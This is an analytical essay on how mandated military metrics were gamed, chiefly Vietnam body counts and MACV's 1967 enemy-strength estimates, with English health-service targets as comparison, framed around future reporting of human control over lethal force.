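# Gamed military performance metrics, from Vietnam body counts to Afghan district control, and what they predict for measures of human control over lethal force

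## Mandated military metrics and five ways they are gamed

A mandated military metric is a number or rating that a higher headquarters, ministry or legislature requires units to report regularly. Since the 1960s the United States and its allies have reported enemy dead, villages under government control, the readiness of their own units and the size of the armies they were training. Each number stood for something that nobody can count directly, such as progress in a war or the strength of an ally. Most of these metrics now have a bad reputation because officers who were judged by them found ways to manipulate the numbers.

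Armed forces may one day order commanders to report a measure of human control over lethal force, meaning how far a person exercises informed judgment over a use of force and is really able to intervene in it. Like those who reported earlier mandated metrics, the officers reporting this one would have reasons to make it look good.

### Why armies without front lines count

In a conventional war, a commander can judge progress by whether the front line has moved, but a guerrilla war has no front line. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks it was perhaps inevitable that the United States would rely on statistics in Vietnam, because the capture of crucial cities could seldom show who was winning. By 1972 the war was turning conventional, and the Americans went back to judging it mainly by shifts in the battle lines.

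Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, has come to symbolize running a war by statistics. The first important step in his career was statistical work that helped the US Army Air Forces manage their operations in the Second World War. He wanted his Vietnam briefings full of statistics and had a startling memory for them. But Moïse writes that it is not clear the armed forces would have been much less statistical without him. They were happy to supply the figures, and their briefings stayed full of them long after he left. That persistence is only suggestive, since an institution can keep a habit that one forceful man taught it. However, the war had no front line even before McNamara arrived, and that would have pushed any secretary of defense towards statistics.

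### Proxies, reliability and validity

In such a war, an army counts proxies, which are countable things that stand in for qualities nobody can count directly. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines a social indicator in much the same way. A proxy can be judged by its reliability, the degree to which different observers give the same rating to the same thing, and by its validity, the degree to which it tracks the quality it stands for.

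A teacher who wants to know how much her pupils' families read might count the books in each house. A colleague who repeated the count the next day would get the same totals, so the count is reliable. But it measures reading poorly, because some families inherit books and others use the library.

The Americans used many such counts in Vietnam. According to Moïse, the things they could measure most accurately were often their own efforts, such as how many strategic hamlets (fortified villages meant to keep guerrillas away from the peasants) they and their ally had built, or the quantity of goods they had provided. Two inspectors would have agreed on those totals, but the totals didn't show whether the government was gaining on the insurgents.

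Moïse's best small case is the South Vietnamese navy's coastal patrols. In 1964 the navy's American advisers began judging the patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month for weapons and other contraband, and pressed for more searches. Patrol vessels then concentrated on waters crowded with fishing boats, where a crew could search many in a short time, and gave less attention to the places where they were more likely to meet the enemy. The patrols may have carried out every search they reported. The evidence is thin, since Moïse relies on one memoir, published in 2021 by the officer who had commanded the patrols, and gives no figures for searches or for the weapons that got through. The account is still easy to believe, because the officer was in a position to know where his own vessels went.

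### Two laws and a fallacy

Three sayings get quoted more or less interchangeably about cases like this one. They make different claims.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks started to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy, and each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own account, gives the wording he used at a conference in Sydney that year: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia credits one of its conference papers with the first reference to the law.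 The blog post describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it omits the original's qualification that regularities only tend to collapse.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote about statistics in public policy in the 1970s. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate inaccurate by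 not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more old burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, which corrupted the justice process as well as the rate. Campbell's cases also included the Vietnam body count, the number of enemy dead that a unit reported after an action. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

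Goodhart's law describes a correlation that stops holding, and Campbell's law adds damage to the thing being measured. In practice, people blur the two. Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) combine them in *Goodhart's Law*, written for the American defence research organisation CNA. They argue that rewarding a measurement creates an incentive to manipulate it, which can raise the score while making the system work worse.

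The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of ignoring what is hard to measure. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, named it in a 1971 speech to marketing executives and described it in four steps. A decision-maker first measures what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes, and then sets aside whatever is hard to measure or gives it an arbitrary number. The third step is to presume that what is hard to measure can't matter much, and the fourth is to deny that it exists. Unlike the problems Goodhart and Campbell described, which arise from pressure on a measure, this one can occur when nobody cheats and all the numbers are accurate.

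In a well-known anecdote about the McNamara fallacy, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara early in 1962 that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then rubbed it out because he could not measure it. But the fallacy fits him imperfectly, because he once rejected statistical evidence too. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he treated as authoritative to argue that the war was going badly. Moïse reports that McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again.

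A measure can fail under pressure without anyone lying. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) takes from earlier work a distinction between three ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. In selection, a general who promotes the battalion commanders with the highest scores will promote some who are good and some who were lucky, so their scores will tend to fall the next year even if every report was honest. Causal intervention means raising a proxy that never produced the quality it was meant to indicate, as if a teacher tried to make pupils better readers by sending free books to every house. Only adversarial behaviour involves someone manipulating the measure for their own ends.

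### Five ways to game a metric, and how each would show

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, define gaming as "reactive subversion" of a target, as when people hit the target and miss the point. They studied hospitals and ambulances in the English health service, which in the early 2000s published ratings that put managers' jobs at risk. The data are far better than any from Vietnam, though the setting is civilian. They also point out that when a report shows a unit has met its target, the people at the top cannot tell whether all is well, whether the staff have neglected whatever nobody measures, whether they have met the letter of the target against its purpose, or whether they have doctored the data.

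The military cases sort into five kinds of gaming, and each leaves different traces.

**False entry** is reporting something that did not happen, as when an officer makes up a body count. The best evidence of it is an independent measurement of the same thing by people who gain nothing from the result. Testimony from those who filed the reports also helps, as does the distribution of the data. English ambulance crews had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Accurate response times should thin out gradually on either side of eight minutes, but some ambulance services had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" times. Independent surveys also suggested false entry in emergency departments. In 2004/05 the official share of patients dealt with within four hours was 96 per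 cent, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time. This gap does not prove lying, because patients misremember and hospitals may have started the clock later than patients did.

**Distorted conduct** is actually doing what raises the number, at the expense of the purpose behind it. The boat searches are an example. Checking the reports against events will not expose it, because the events took place. A record of where the effort went before and after the pressure began, and a separate measure of the purpose, would expose it. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms, kept for another reason, showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

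**Redefinition** means changing a reported number by changing what a category includes, when the underlying facts have not changed. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters that ran the war in the South, did this with its estimate of enemy strength in 1967. Its September summary gave a total of 295,840. In October the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose significantly, but the total fell to 235,852 because it no longer included the part-time militias or the "political" category of party members and administrators. An analyst can detect redefinition by comparing the two definitions and recomputing one of the totals. Showing motive requires documents, since a headquarters might have a legitimate reason for not counting part-time militiamen as troops. Moïse cites messages from August 1967 in which MACV's two senior generals, William Westmoreland and Creighton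 Abrams, warned that the press would react very badly to a higher total and suggested leaving the militias out.

**Discretionary upgrade** is harder to prove because the rules allow officials to use their judgment to raise a rating above what the data give. Officers whose careers benefited when their districts seemed to be doing well could influence the ratings of South Vietnamese hamlets, and Moïse considers this by far the most important reason those ratings ran high. An investigator can learn nothing from a single upgrade, since the official may know something that isn't in the data, but can learn more from a pattern. If the system keeps both the calculated rating and the final one, anybody can count the upgrades and downgrades, then check whether the upgraded units did as well as their ratings predicted.

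**Selective publication** is releasing, classifying or ending a data series according to what it shows. Every published figure may still be true. At the start of 1961 the United States had roughly 900 to 1,000 military personnel in South Vietnam, above even the revised limit of 685 under the Geneva Accords, and Washington did not release the number. Late that year President Kennedy decided on an increase so large that concealment became pointless, and from then on the government regularly published reasonably accurate figures. A sign of selective publication is a series that stops when its contents become awkward or starts when they no longer matter. Confirming it usually requires the hidden numbers, which can take decades to come out.

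A gamed metric may still improve performance. At the end of March 2003, the English health service reported virtually no patients waiting more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the same regime. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the English improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. They suspect that central government may have preferred not to look. Goodhart's supposed account includes the same suspicion about authorities in general, that they want to show success once they have set a target and may ignore manipulation they notice.

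### Honest error

People who are not gaming a metric also report wrong numbers. Bevan and Hood call them "honest triers", who do not advertise their failures but do not fiddle the data either. Late in 1967 MACV discovered that it had been seriously undercounting South Vietnamese combat deaths, because the South Vietnamese reports covered only men who died promptly after being hit. Adding those who died later of their wounds raised the 1966 figure from 9,469 to 11,953, about 26 per cent. The low figures had hurt the South Vietnamese army, which supplied them, by feeding American complaints that it was not doing its share of the fighting. Honest errors tend to result from faulty procedures, need not favour the person reporting, and are corrected once discovered.

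A number can begin as an error and later be gamed without changing. MACV's figure for the enemy's "political" personnel was 39,175 in January 1966 and still 39,175 in the autumn of 1967. At first this was neglect, because officers had to report a figure and had hardly studied the question. By early 1967, however, MACV's own intelligence staff knew the figure was much too low, and by May their chief was ready to issue new estimates that would have roughly doubled it. Westmoreland, worried about the press, Congress and the president, blocked the change.

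## The Vietnam body count: procedure, pressure and false reporting

When Westmoreland blocked the higher estimate of enemy strength, he had to worry about his plan for winning the war as well as the newspapers, because the plan required that strength to fall. Washington never allowed large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so the American military, as Moïse explains, placed much of its hope in attrition. This meant killing enemy soldiers inside South Vietnam faster than they could be replaced. If communist forces shrank until they plainly had no chance of winning, their leaders might give up. The crossover point was when enemy losses would overtake replacements.

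### Why attrition made the dead the measure

In the early 1960s the Americans focused mainly on two ratios, one comparing the two sides' losses of men and the other comparing the weapons each side had captured. Moïse notes that the weapons figures were much more reliable. But they could not show whether the enemy was running out of soldiers, and once the United States escalated the war, the main statistics became each side's strength and losses.

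The arithmetic of the crossover point is simple. Enemy strength at the end of a month equals strength at the start, plus recruits from the South and reinforcements from the North, minus losses. It falls only when the losses exceed the recruits and reinforcements together. MACV based its figure for losses mainly on the body count, with one large adjustment. For every hundred known dead it assumed another 28 men, and by 1967 another 35, who would die of their wounds after evacuation or suffer permanent disability. Its estimate from 1967 was therefore:

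enemy losses = 1.35 × body count

So each invented body took 1.35 men off the enemy's strength on paper. If the enemy could add, say, 10,000 men a month, MACV would calculate that it had reached the crossover point at about 7,400 bodies a month. If a quarter of those bodies were invented, real losses by the same formula would be 7,500, and the enemy would be gaining 2,500 men a month while the reports showed no growth, unless uncounted deaths made up the difference.

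A commander could have tested the theory by watching whether enemy strength fell, but the strength estimates were compromised too. In August 1967 Phillip Davidson, MACV's intelligence chief, told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that this reflected the truth. MACV's summary for 31 January 1968, as the communists began the nationwide Tet Offensive, showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July its analysts admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501, about two-thirds higher. Davidson may have been sincere, but after telling his analysts which way the figure must move, he could no longer use it to check whether he was right.

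### From the battlefield to Saigon

The company or platoon that held the ground after a fight made the count and reported it to battalion headquarters, which added up its companies' figures and reported the total to brigade. Brigade reported to division, division to the corps-level headquarters above it, and that headquarters to MACV in Saigon. Each level could pass a number upward by radio, but checking it meant sending someone to the battlefield, often through country the enemy still used.

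H. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the 1991 war against Iraq, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. In 1991 he said on television that he and other officers "all knew that we had lied about body count". In the account that Moïse quotes, people would radio him after a battle to ask for his figure. When he said he didn't know, they told him, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count." Eventually he would say 250 to make them stop asking.

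Schwarzkopf's number was pure false entry, since it was not based on any count, and the callers knew that as well as he did. Their "we have to" suggests that someone further up was waiting for a figure, in which case at least two levels of command knew the number was worthless before it reached a third. He was speaking some two decades later, and 250 may have been a typical number and not one he remembered sending. Still, his account is more believable because it reflected badly on him and he had no need to give it.

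Other veterans remember a stricter procedure. One man who served on tanks says that in every unit he was attached to, a senior officer had to verify a report of enemy casualties before anyone accepted it. More than once, his crew hauled bodies from remote battle sites on the back decks of their tanks so that a battalion or brigade officer could see them. Several times they sat in the sun guarding corpses until the official count, and then had to bury them. He had never heard the phrase "body count" until he came home.

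Both men can be right, because units fought in different ways and had different commanders. A tank crew could carry the dead to an officer, but an infantry company on foot in the jungle, expecting another attack, mostly couldn't. Having an officer inspect the dead would have stopped anyone from inventing 250 bodies, but that officer belonged to the same chain of command and shared in the credit. Inspection also did not always settle whether a dead man had been a soldier, and Moïse reports that officers commonly exaggerated by counting civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy troops.

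An honest count based on inspecting bodies could also be too low, because Communist troops took great pains to remove their dead. The tank veteran found wooden hooks that they used to drag bodies away. American units therefore reported "probables", men they believed they had killed but could not find, alongside the confirmed dead. The veteran thinks some commanders may have reported the sum of the two figures, but he doubts that this was systematic. Such a report would present estimates as counts without inventing any deaths.

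The count could also grow as it passed up the chain of command. A company commander said that the Americans lost 78 men and found ten enemy bodies in a 1967 battle near Dak To, in the Central Highlands. The official count of enemy dead was 475, and he blamed Westmoreland for the change. His account does not explain how anyone reached that figure, but staff officers may have added men they thought artillery had killed out of sight.

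Writers disagree about how reliably deaths from artillery and bombing were counted. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, grants that platoons collected their counts haphazardly but argues that the totals were reasonably accurate by the time they reached MACV. Its main reason is that the largest share of the dead came from artillery and air strikes, where assessment was "more controlled and conservative", and not from small infantry patrols, whose reports were easiest to inflate. This is hard to reconcile with Moïse, who writes that it was seldom practical to inspect a bombarded area afterwards and count bodies.

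In 1969 Douglas Kinnard, an American brigadier general who had just taken command of the artillery of II Field Force, a corps-sized headquarters, asked to meet whoever selected the intelligence targets for night firing. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* recounts that a first lieutenant showed him how he had for months picked points at random from the areas where the rules allowed firing. Men firing at random points in the dark had no obvious way of knowing whom they had hit, which makes the optimistic view harder to accept. The story concerns only how targets were chosen, however, and a headquarters careless about targets might still have been strict about claiming deaths.

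### What a high count was worth

MACV put heavy pressure on unit commanders to report high counts, and Moïse says that an officer who failed to do so hurt his chances of promotion. BDM Corporation's *A Study of Strategic Lessons Learned in Vietnam* (1980), written under contract to the Army, lists the body count with bomb tonnages, artillery rounds fired, and patrols sent out. It concludes that these were "important statistics for promotion and decorations" but in no way measured progress towards American goals.

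An officer who reported a low count could also lose his command. One general wrote in answer to a survey that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (removal from command). Officers typically held a command for only six months anyway, and Kinnard recalled having to attend ceremonies for outgoing and incoming commanders almost weekly. That left an officer little time to make a district safer, and his successor would get the credit if it happened later, but he could report a body count on the evening of the fighting.

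The pressure reached the men who did the counting. In a 1970 Army study of military professionalism, junior officers said they were given quotas and ordered to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. The most common response among the young combat officers was that "nobody out there believes the body count". At hearings that antiwar veterans held in 1971, a former soldier described a badge his unit issued whose Vietnamese name meant "Kill Cong". Chuck Hagel, a later secretary of defense who served as a sergeant in the 9th Infantry Division, remembered commanders using the count as the measure of a unit's success.

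The usual figure for comparing units was the kill ratio, reported enemy dead divided by friendly dead. The friendly count was hard to fake because the army had names and families for its own dead, and Moïse considers the weekly totals of Americans killed in combat quite accurate. That left the enemy count open to manipulation. Officers who had lost many men had the most to gain from inflating it, since a large enemy count could make a disaster look like a success. In the Dak To case, ten enemy bodies for 78 American dead gives a kill ratio of about 0.13, while 475 gives about 6.

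Some commanders ignored the body count. Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, disliked it as much as he disliked attrition. HistoryNet quotes him telling an interviewer that he didn't know his division's figure, "and I didn't care a hell of a lot". He later became the Army's chief of staff. A general could evidently disregard the count and still advance, but a lieutenant colonel commanding a battalion, who still had to win his next promotion, risked more by doing so.

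### Kinnard's survey of the generals

The most widely quoted evidence about false reporting comes from Kinnard. He had worked inside the reporting system as head of operations analysis on MACV's operations staff in 1966 and 1967. After retiring in 1970, he earned a doctorate at Princeton and taught political science at the University of Vermont. When he learned that Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor at MACV, was seriously ill, he decided to question the war's generals before their memories faded. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*.

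Kinnard's survey covered Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. They ranged from commanders of separate infantry brigades and field force artillery to the four-star generals who had led MACV, according to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, writing in the college's online journal War Room. According to a September 1977 news report in Stars and Stripes, the American forces' newspaper, 183 men qualified. Nine had died and Kinnard left himself out, which leaves 173. In September 1974 he mailed each of them a 60-item questionnaire, promising anonymity and asking about what they had seen first-hand.

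Published response rates differ. The World of Books blurb for the book gives 67 per cent but also misdates the survey to 1947, and the Barnes & Noble blurb for the thirtieth-anniversary edition gives "nearly 70%". The right figure is almost certainly 64 per cent, which appears in Jones's account of the book and in the 1977 news report, whose reporter interviewed Kinnard. That is about 110 of the 173 generals, many of whom added pages of comments. Kinnard then interviewed a selected group of them.

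On the body count, 61 per cent of the generals who answered, about 67 of them, chose the words "often inflated". Some later accounts say that 61 per cent called the counts "grossly exaggerated", but that stronger phrase comes from one general's written comment, which attributed the exaggeration to the interest shown by people like McNamara and Westmoreland. In other comments, one general called the counts "a fake – totally worthless" and another called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". A third had served with a division commander whose reports he never believed, and a fourth shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on body-counting missions.

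Several of the survey answers concern whether even an accurate count would have been useful. Fifty-five per cent of respondents called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". Old Hickory's Weblog's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) reports that 56 per cent thought the war's managers had not sufficiently considered the enemy's will and determination. That is a criticism of attrition itself, which assumed that the communist leaders would give up at some level of losses. Even an accurate count of the dead could not show what that level was.

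### What the generals' answers can prove

The survey is strong evidence that false reporting was common. The generals who answered had run the system, some had presumably won promotion partly on its figures, and their answers damaged their own profession's reputation. The promise of anonymity mattered, because after publication Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to ask which general had made a particular comment. Kinnard refused to tell him. In 1983, during Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS, a federal court subpoenaed the questionnaires on the network's behalf, and Kinnard hired lawyers to resist.

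The answers still left generals room to protect themselves. An officer who chose "often inflated" could blame McNamara, Westmoreland or the division next door without mentioning his own reports. The generals were also writing after American troops had left, when disowning the body count could do them less harm than in 1967. Most of them had not counted bodies themselves. A division commander knew how much pressure he had applied and what he suspected about the replies, but he knew less than a captain did about what was on the ground. The junior officers in the 1970 study, who saw the reporting from below, agreed with the generals.

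The generals who did not reply could change the percentage, though probably not the conclusion. The share of the whole group calling the counts often inflated would be 39 per cent if all of them had disagreed and 75 per cent if all had agreed. Even at 39 per cent, about 67 senior commanders believed that the Army's main measure of success was often false.

The survey does not show how large the error was, because "often" describes only how frequently reports were inflated. Suppose commanders inflated half the reports from a series of battles of equal size. If each of them added a tenth, the total would be 5 per cent too high. If each of them doubled the figure, it would be 50 per cent too high. A general who knew about either set of reports could honestly choose "often".

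The generals' judgment also calls for caution. In the same questionnaire, 57 per cent called the South Vietnamese army adequate and gave it better than even chances of holding out, and another 8 per cent rated it a very acceptable fighting force. The army collapsed in April 1975, about seven months after Kinnard mailed the survey. Predicting an ally's fate is harder than remembering whether one's subordinates lied, so the failed forecast does not discredit the answers on the body count. But it is a reason not to convert those answers into an error rate, which the generals never measured.

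Lying about bodies was widespread, but MACV may not have greatly overstated the enemy's total losses. Moïse argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them. Disease killed some and bombardment killed others out of sight, and he thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones.

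## How far Vietnam body counts were inflated

Moïse's view that the Americans may not have greatly overstated enemy losses and the generals' view that the counts were often false can both be right. Writers who call the body count inflated may mean that units reported bodies that did not exist, that units reported dead civilians as soldiers, or that the total for the whole war exceeded the number of communist soldiers who died. The first two raise the total, but enemy deaths that nobody saw lower it, so the total could be close to the truth even if many reports were false.

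### Invented bodies and dead civilians

The best-known attempt to correct the count comes from Guenter Lewy, an American political scientist who published a history of the war in 1978. He started from the official total of 950,765 communist soldiers killed between 1965 and 1974. Defense Department officials believed the body count should be cut by 30 per cent, which left about 666,000. Lewy then assumed that as many as a third of these, about 222,000, were civilians whom units had reported as enemy dead. Subtracting them left 444,000 soldiers, less than half the official total.

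Lewy's figure of 444,000 is a rough estimate. He cut a total of 950,765 communist deaths by 30 per cent, based on officials' opinion, and then by a third, which was his own assumption. He also applied the cuts to some deaths that American units had not reported. The Pentagon put communist deaths at 39,000 in 1973 and 61,000 in 1974, when almost all American troops had left, so pressure on American commanders can hardly have inflated those figures. Those two years explain nearly all of the difference between 950,765 and the 851,000 that the United States claimed for 1965 to 1972.

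The share of civilians in the body counts is harder to estimate than the share of invented bodies. An inspector could establish that a reported body did not exist, but classifying a real one was harder because many guerrillas fought part-time without uniforms, and some of the dead were labourers the communists had forced to work for them. American operations reports had no established way of separating civilian dead from enemy dead. In free-fire zones, where the rules presumed that anyone present was hostile, units counted everyone they killed as enemy.

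The journalist Nick Turse quotes an Air Force captain who counted 62 bodies after an air strike and recorded them as women, children and old people. The captain later read an official tally of 130 Viet Cong (southern communist fighters) killed. If he remembered correctly, more than half of the reported dead did not exist and the rest were apparently civilians. One case cannot show how inflated the count was across the war, but this one is hard to reconcile with *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), a War on the Rocks article that defends the count and describes assessments of artillery and air strikes as controlled and conservative.

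### The total for the whole war

To account for the badly wounded, MACV added 28 men, and later 35, to its estimate of enemy losses for every hundred known dead. The increase from 28 to 35 raised estimated losses by about 5 per cent for the same number of bodies. The addition may have been reasonable, but it multiplied any errors in the body count and did not correct for inflation. It also mixed disabled survivors with the dead, so nobody can check MACV's figure for losses against a figure for deaths. The American figure to compare with other estimates is the number killed, 851,000 or 950,765 depending on the years covered.

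In 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that 1.1 million communist soldiers had died. If accurate, that figure would mean that the American count was too low. Moïse cites a Vietnamese official history that gives 1.1 million dead and another 300,000 missing. He suspects that these are rough estimates, because both appear to be rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, and says only that they are not obviously inconsistent with the American claim.

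A more detailed Vietnamese government survey from 2017 lists 849,018 military dead from 1960 to 1975 and another 232,000 missing, about 1.08 million in all. A rough estimate from surveys of military units is that 30 to 40 per cent of these 1.08 million died outside combat. That would leave about 650,000 to 760,000 combat deaths, making the American total of 950,765 between a quarter and a half too high. The real excess would be larger, since the Vietnamese figures cover more years and include deaths in Laos and Cambodia.

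Askonas writes that, given what historians now know about North Vietnamese casualties, the American estimates do not appear to have been off by more than 15 or 20 per cent. He shows no calculation. The Vietnamese figures can produce an error within that limit, since the American count of 950,765 is 12 per cent below the Vietnamese total of 1.08 million. But that total includes men who died of disease or in accidents. Without them, the American count is too high, and by more than 12 per cent.

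Demographers have estimated deaths without using either army's reports. In 1995 Charles Hirschman and colleagues estimated that about 882,000 Vietnamese soldiers and civilians died in the war between 1965 and 1975, within a range of 791,000 to 1,141,000. About 655,000 of the dead were males over 15. South Vietnam recorded some 230,000 combat deaths in its own forces between 1965 and 1974. Subtracting those leaves about 425,000 men, communist soldiers and male civilians combined. That is less than half the official American total and close to Lewy's lower figure. Even at the top of the range, with the same proportion of men, the remainder would be only about 617,000. This is the strongest evidence that the official total was much too high, but the study had a fairly small sample and may have missed the areas where most people died.

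In a 2008 analysis of World Health Survey data, Ziad Obermeyer and two colleagues estimated 1.7 million war deaths between 1965 and 1974, which could include Hanoi's figure of 1.1 million dead soldiers. The two studies' estimates differ by about 800,000 deaths, nearly as many as the Americans claimed to have inflicted by 1972. That gap is too large for the studies to show whether the American claim was off by a fifth, or even whether it was too high or too low.

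Averaging the published estimates does not show how far the counts were inflated, because the estimates are not independent and do not all cover the same period. *Vietnam War*, an online compilation of death tolls, lists figures for communist military deaths from 500,000 to 1.1 million, with a median of about 875,000, close to the American claim. The number 666,000 appears under two authors' names, and several of the highest figures cover the entire conflict, not only the American years.

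### Deaths that nobody counted

Moïse argues that uncounted deaths offset, and perhaps more than offset, the false reports. He bases this on his belief that troops could count fewer than half of the communist dead, and does not try to measure the total.

He gives no data for the figure of half, but the 2017 Vietnamese figures make it plausible. If 30 to 40 per cent of the dead died outside combat, the share troops could count would fall below half once they missed 17 to 29 per cent of the combat deaths.

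The argument has a consequence that is easy to overlook. In symbols:

reported total = enemy soldiers counted + false entries

true total = enemy soldiers counted + enemy soldiers nobody counted

The reported total matches the actual number of enemy dead only when the number of false entries equals the number of uncounted dead. So if Moïse is right to defend the total, and troops could count fewer than half of the dead, most of the entries must have been false.

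Lewy's lower figure implies almost the same thing, since cutting 950,765 to 444,000 removes 53 per cent of the entries. But Lewy treated the remaining 444,000 as the total number of communist soldiers who died, which would be correct only if units had counted every death. If they counted fewer than half, as Moïse's reasoning suggests, then more than 888,000 died. That is close to the American claim, although Hirschman's study points to a much lower number. The 888,000 estimate is also crude, because the official total already included many deaths from artillery and bombing, some of which must have been estimated rather than seen.

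A hypothetical example shows how far a total like this can be trusted. Suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers die in a province in one year. Two American battalions find 300 bodies each, and the other 400 soldiers die of disease, in bombing, or in fights after which their comrades carry away the bodies. Battalion A reports its 300 plus 250 invented bodies and 150 dead civilians, while Battalion B reports only its 300.

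| | Enemy soldiers counted | Invented bodies | Civilians reported as soldiers | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion A | 300 | 250 | 150 | 700 |
| Battalion B | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Province | 600 | 250 | 150 | 1,000 |

The province's total is exactly right, although 40 per cent of its entries are false. A historian could use the total to describe the war's death toll, but a general could not use the battalion counts to decide which colonel to promote. Battalion A looks more than twice as effective as Battalion B, although both found the same number of dead soldiers.

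The total is also a poor guide to whether the war is going well. Suppose a province correctly reports 1,000 enemy deaths one year because its false entries happen to equal the deaths it misses. The next year 800 enemy soldiers die and the battalions count 480 of them. If commanders press harder for high counts and false entries rise to 520, the province will report 1,000 again and hide a fall of a fifth. The two errors need not move together, since ambition drives the false entries while disease, bombing and terrain drive the uncounted deaths. Nobody in the province could know that the first year's total was right without knowing how many deaths went uncounted. These were serious defects for MACV, which was looking for the crossover point, when enemy losses would exceed replacements.

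### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

To calculate the crossover point, MACV had to estimate enemy losses and also the number of enemy soldiers, which intelligence officers called the order of battle. Its September 1967 total of 295,840 included an unchanged figure for political personnel and another for "irregulars", meaning village guerrillas and part-time militiamen, which had stood at 112,760 since May 1966. Together, these two figures made up just over half of the total. Moïse thinks they were based on so little study that they did not deserve to be called guesses.

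According to the CIA's own history of its role in Vietnam policy, McNamara had begun to doubt MACV's claims of progress, and in April 1967 he took the extraordinary step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for regular assessments of enemy strength. Sam Adams, the agency's most diligent researcher on the subject, had already arrived at an estimate of 600,000. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, put the total at about 500,000. He thought MACV's figures for regular units were fairly reliable and that the main error was in its count of irregulars, who numbered perhaps more than 300,000.

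MACV had counted the militias for years, and its senior officers proposed leaving them out only when better numbers were likely to raise the total. MACV argued that such a loose, part-time force was hard to categorize, that there was little firm intelligence about it, and that it contributed little to the enemy's war effort. These arguments were reasonable. A man who guarded his hamlet a few nights a week was not the equal of a North Vietnamese regular, and R. Jack Smith, a senior CIA official who approved the eventual compromise, called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy".

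On 20 August 1967 Abrams cabled that total enemy strength would be 420,000 to 431,000 if the militias were included, compared with the figure of about 299,000 given to the press. Davidson told his officers that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press was already using. Gaines Hawkins, the colonel who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, privately admitted to the CIA analyst George Allen that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000.

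Carver took a team to Saigon in September to negotiate. MACV's officers would accept nothing above 298,000, and he cabled home that Westmoreland had evidently given what amounted to an order to that effect. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a politically unacceptable total of over 400,000. After three days of argument Carver gave way. The agreed total was 249,000, with a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadres and no figure for the militias.

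Participants disagree about whether Richard Helms, the CIA director, ordered Carver to settle. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember doing so, and that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. The CIA's history is one side's account of the dispute, but it is credible on this point because it describes the agency's retreat as giving in to political pressure.

MACV's October summary put enemy strength at 235,852, a fall of 20 per cent in a month. Under the old categories, Abrams's figures would have shown a rise of more than 40 per cent. In November a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which gave the president the agreed view of the intelligence agencies, put regulars and guerrillas together at 208,000 at most. The equivalent estimate in July 1966 had been 285,000 to 305,000. The text explained that the categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organization was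 considerably larger, but the conclusions gave only the lower numbers. About a week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy saw his strength "steadily declining".

The political scientist James Wirtz has argued that the dispute was fundamentally about definitions, with each organization counting different people as combatants. Moïse calls this argument a misunderstanding in his annotated bibliography of the dispute. He admits that he is biased, having written a book on the subject, but the order of events supports him, because the definitions changed only after Westmoreland had blocked higher numbers for the existing categories.

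Carver defended the compromise for years afterwards, arguing that the communists' failure to follow up the Tet Offensive showed they had been weaker than the higher estimates indicated. The fighting of 1968 makes this hard to accept. For 21 weeks from the end of January, very heavy combat continued without a break and killed an average of 403 Americans a week. Moïse thinks the communists could sustain it, despite severe casualties, partly because they had been far stronger in January than MACV acknowledged. Daniel Graham, who ran MACV's estimates and had defended the 300,000 ceiling against Carver, told Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed the figure.

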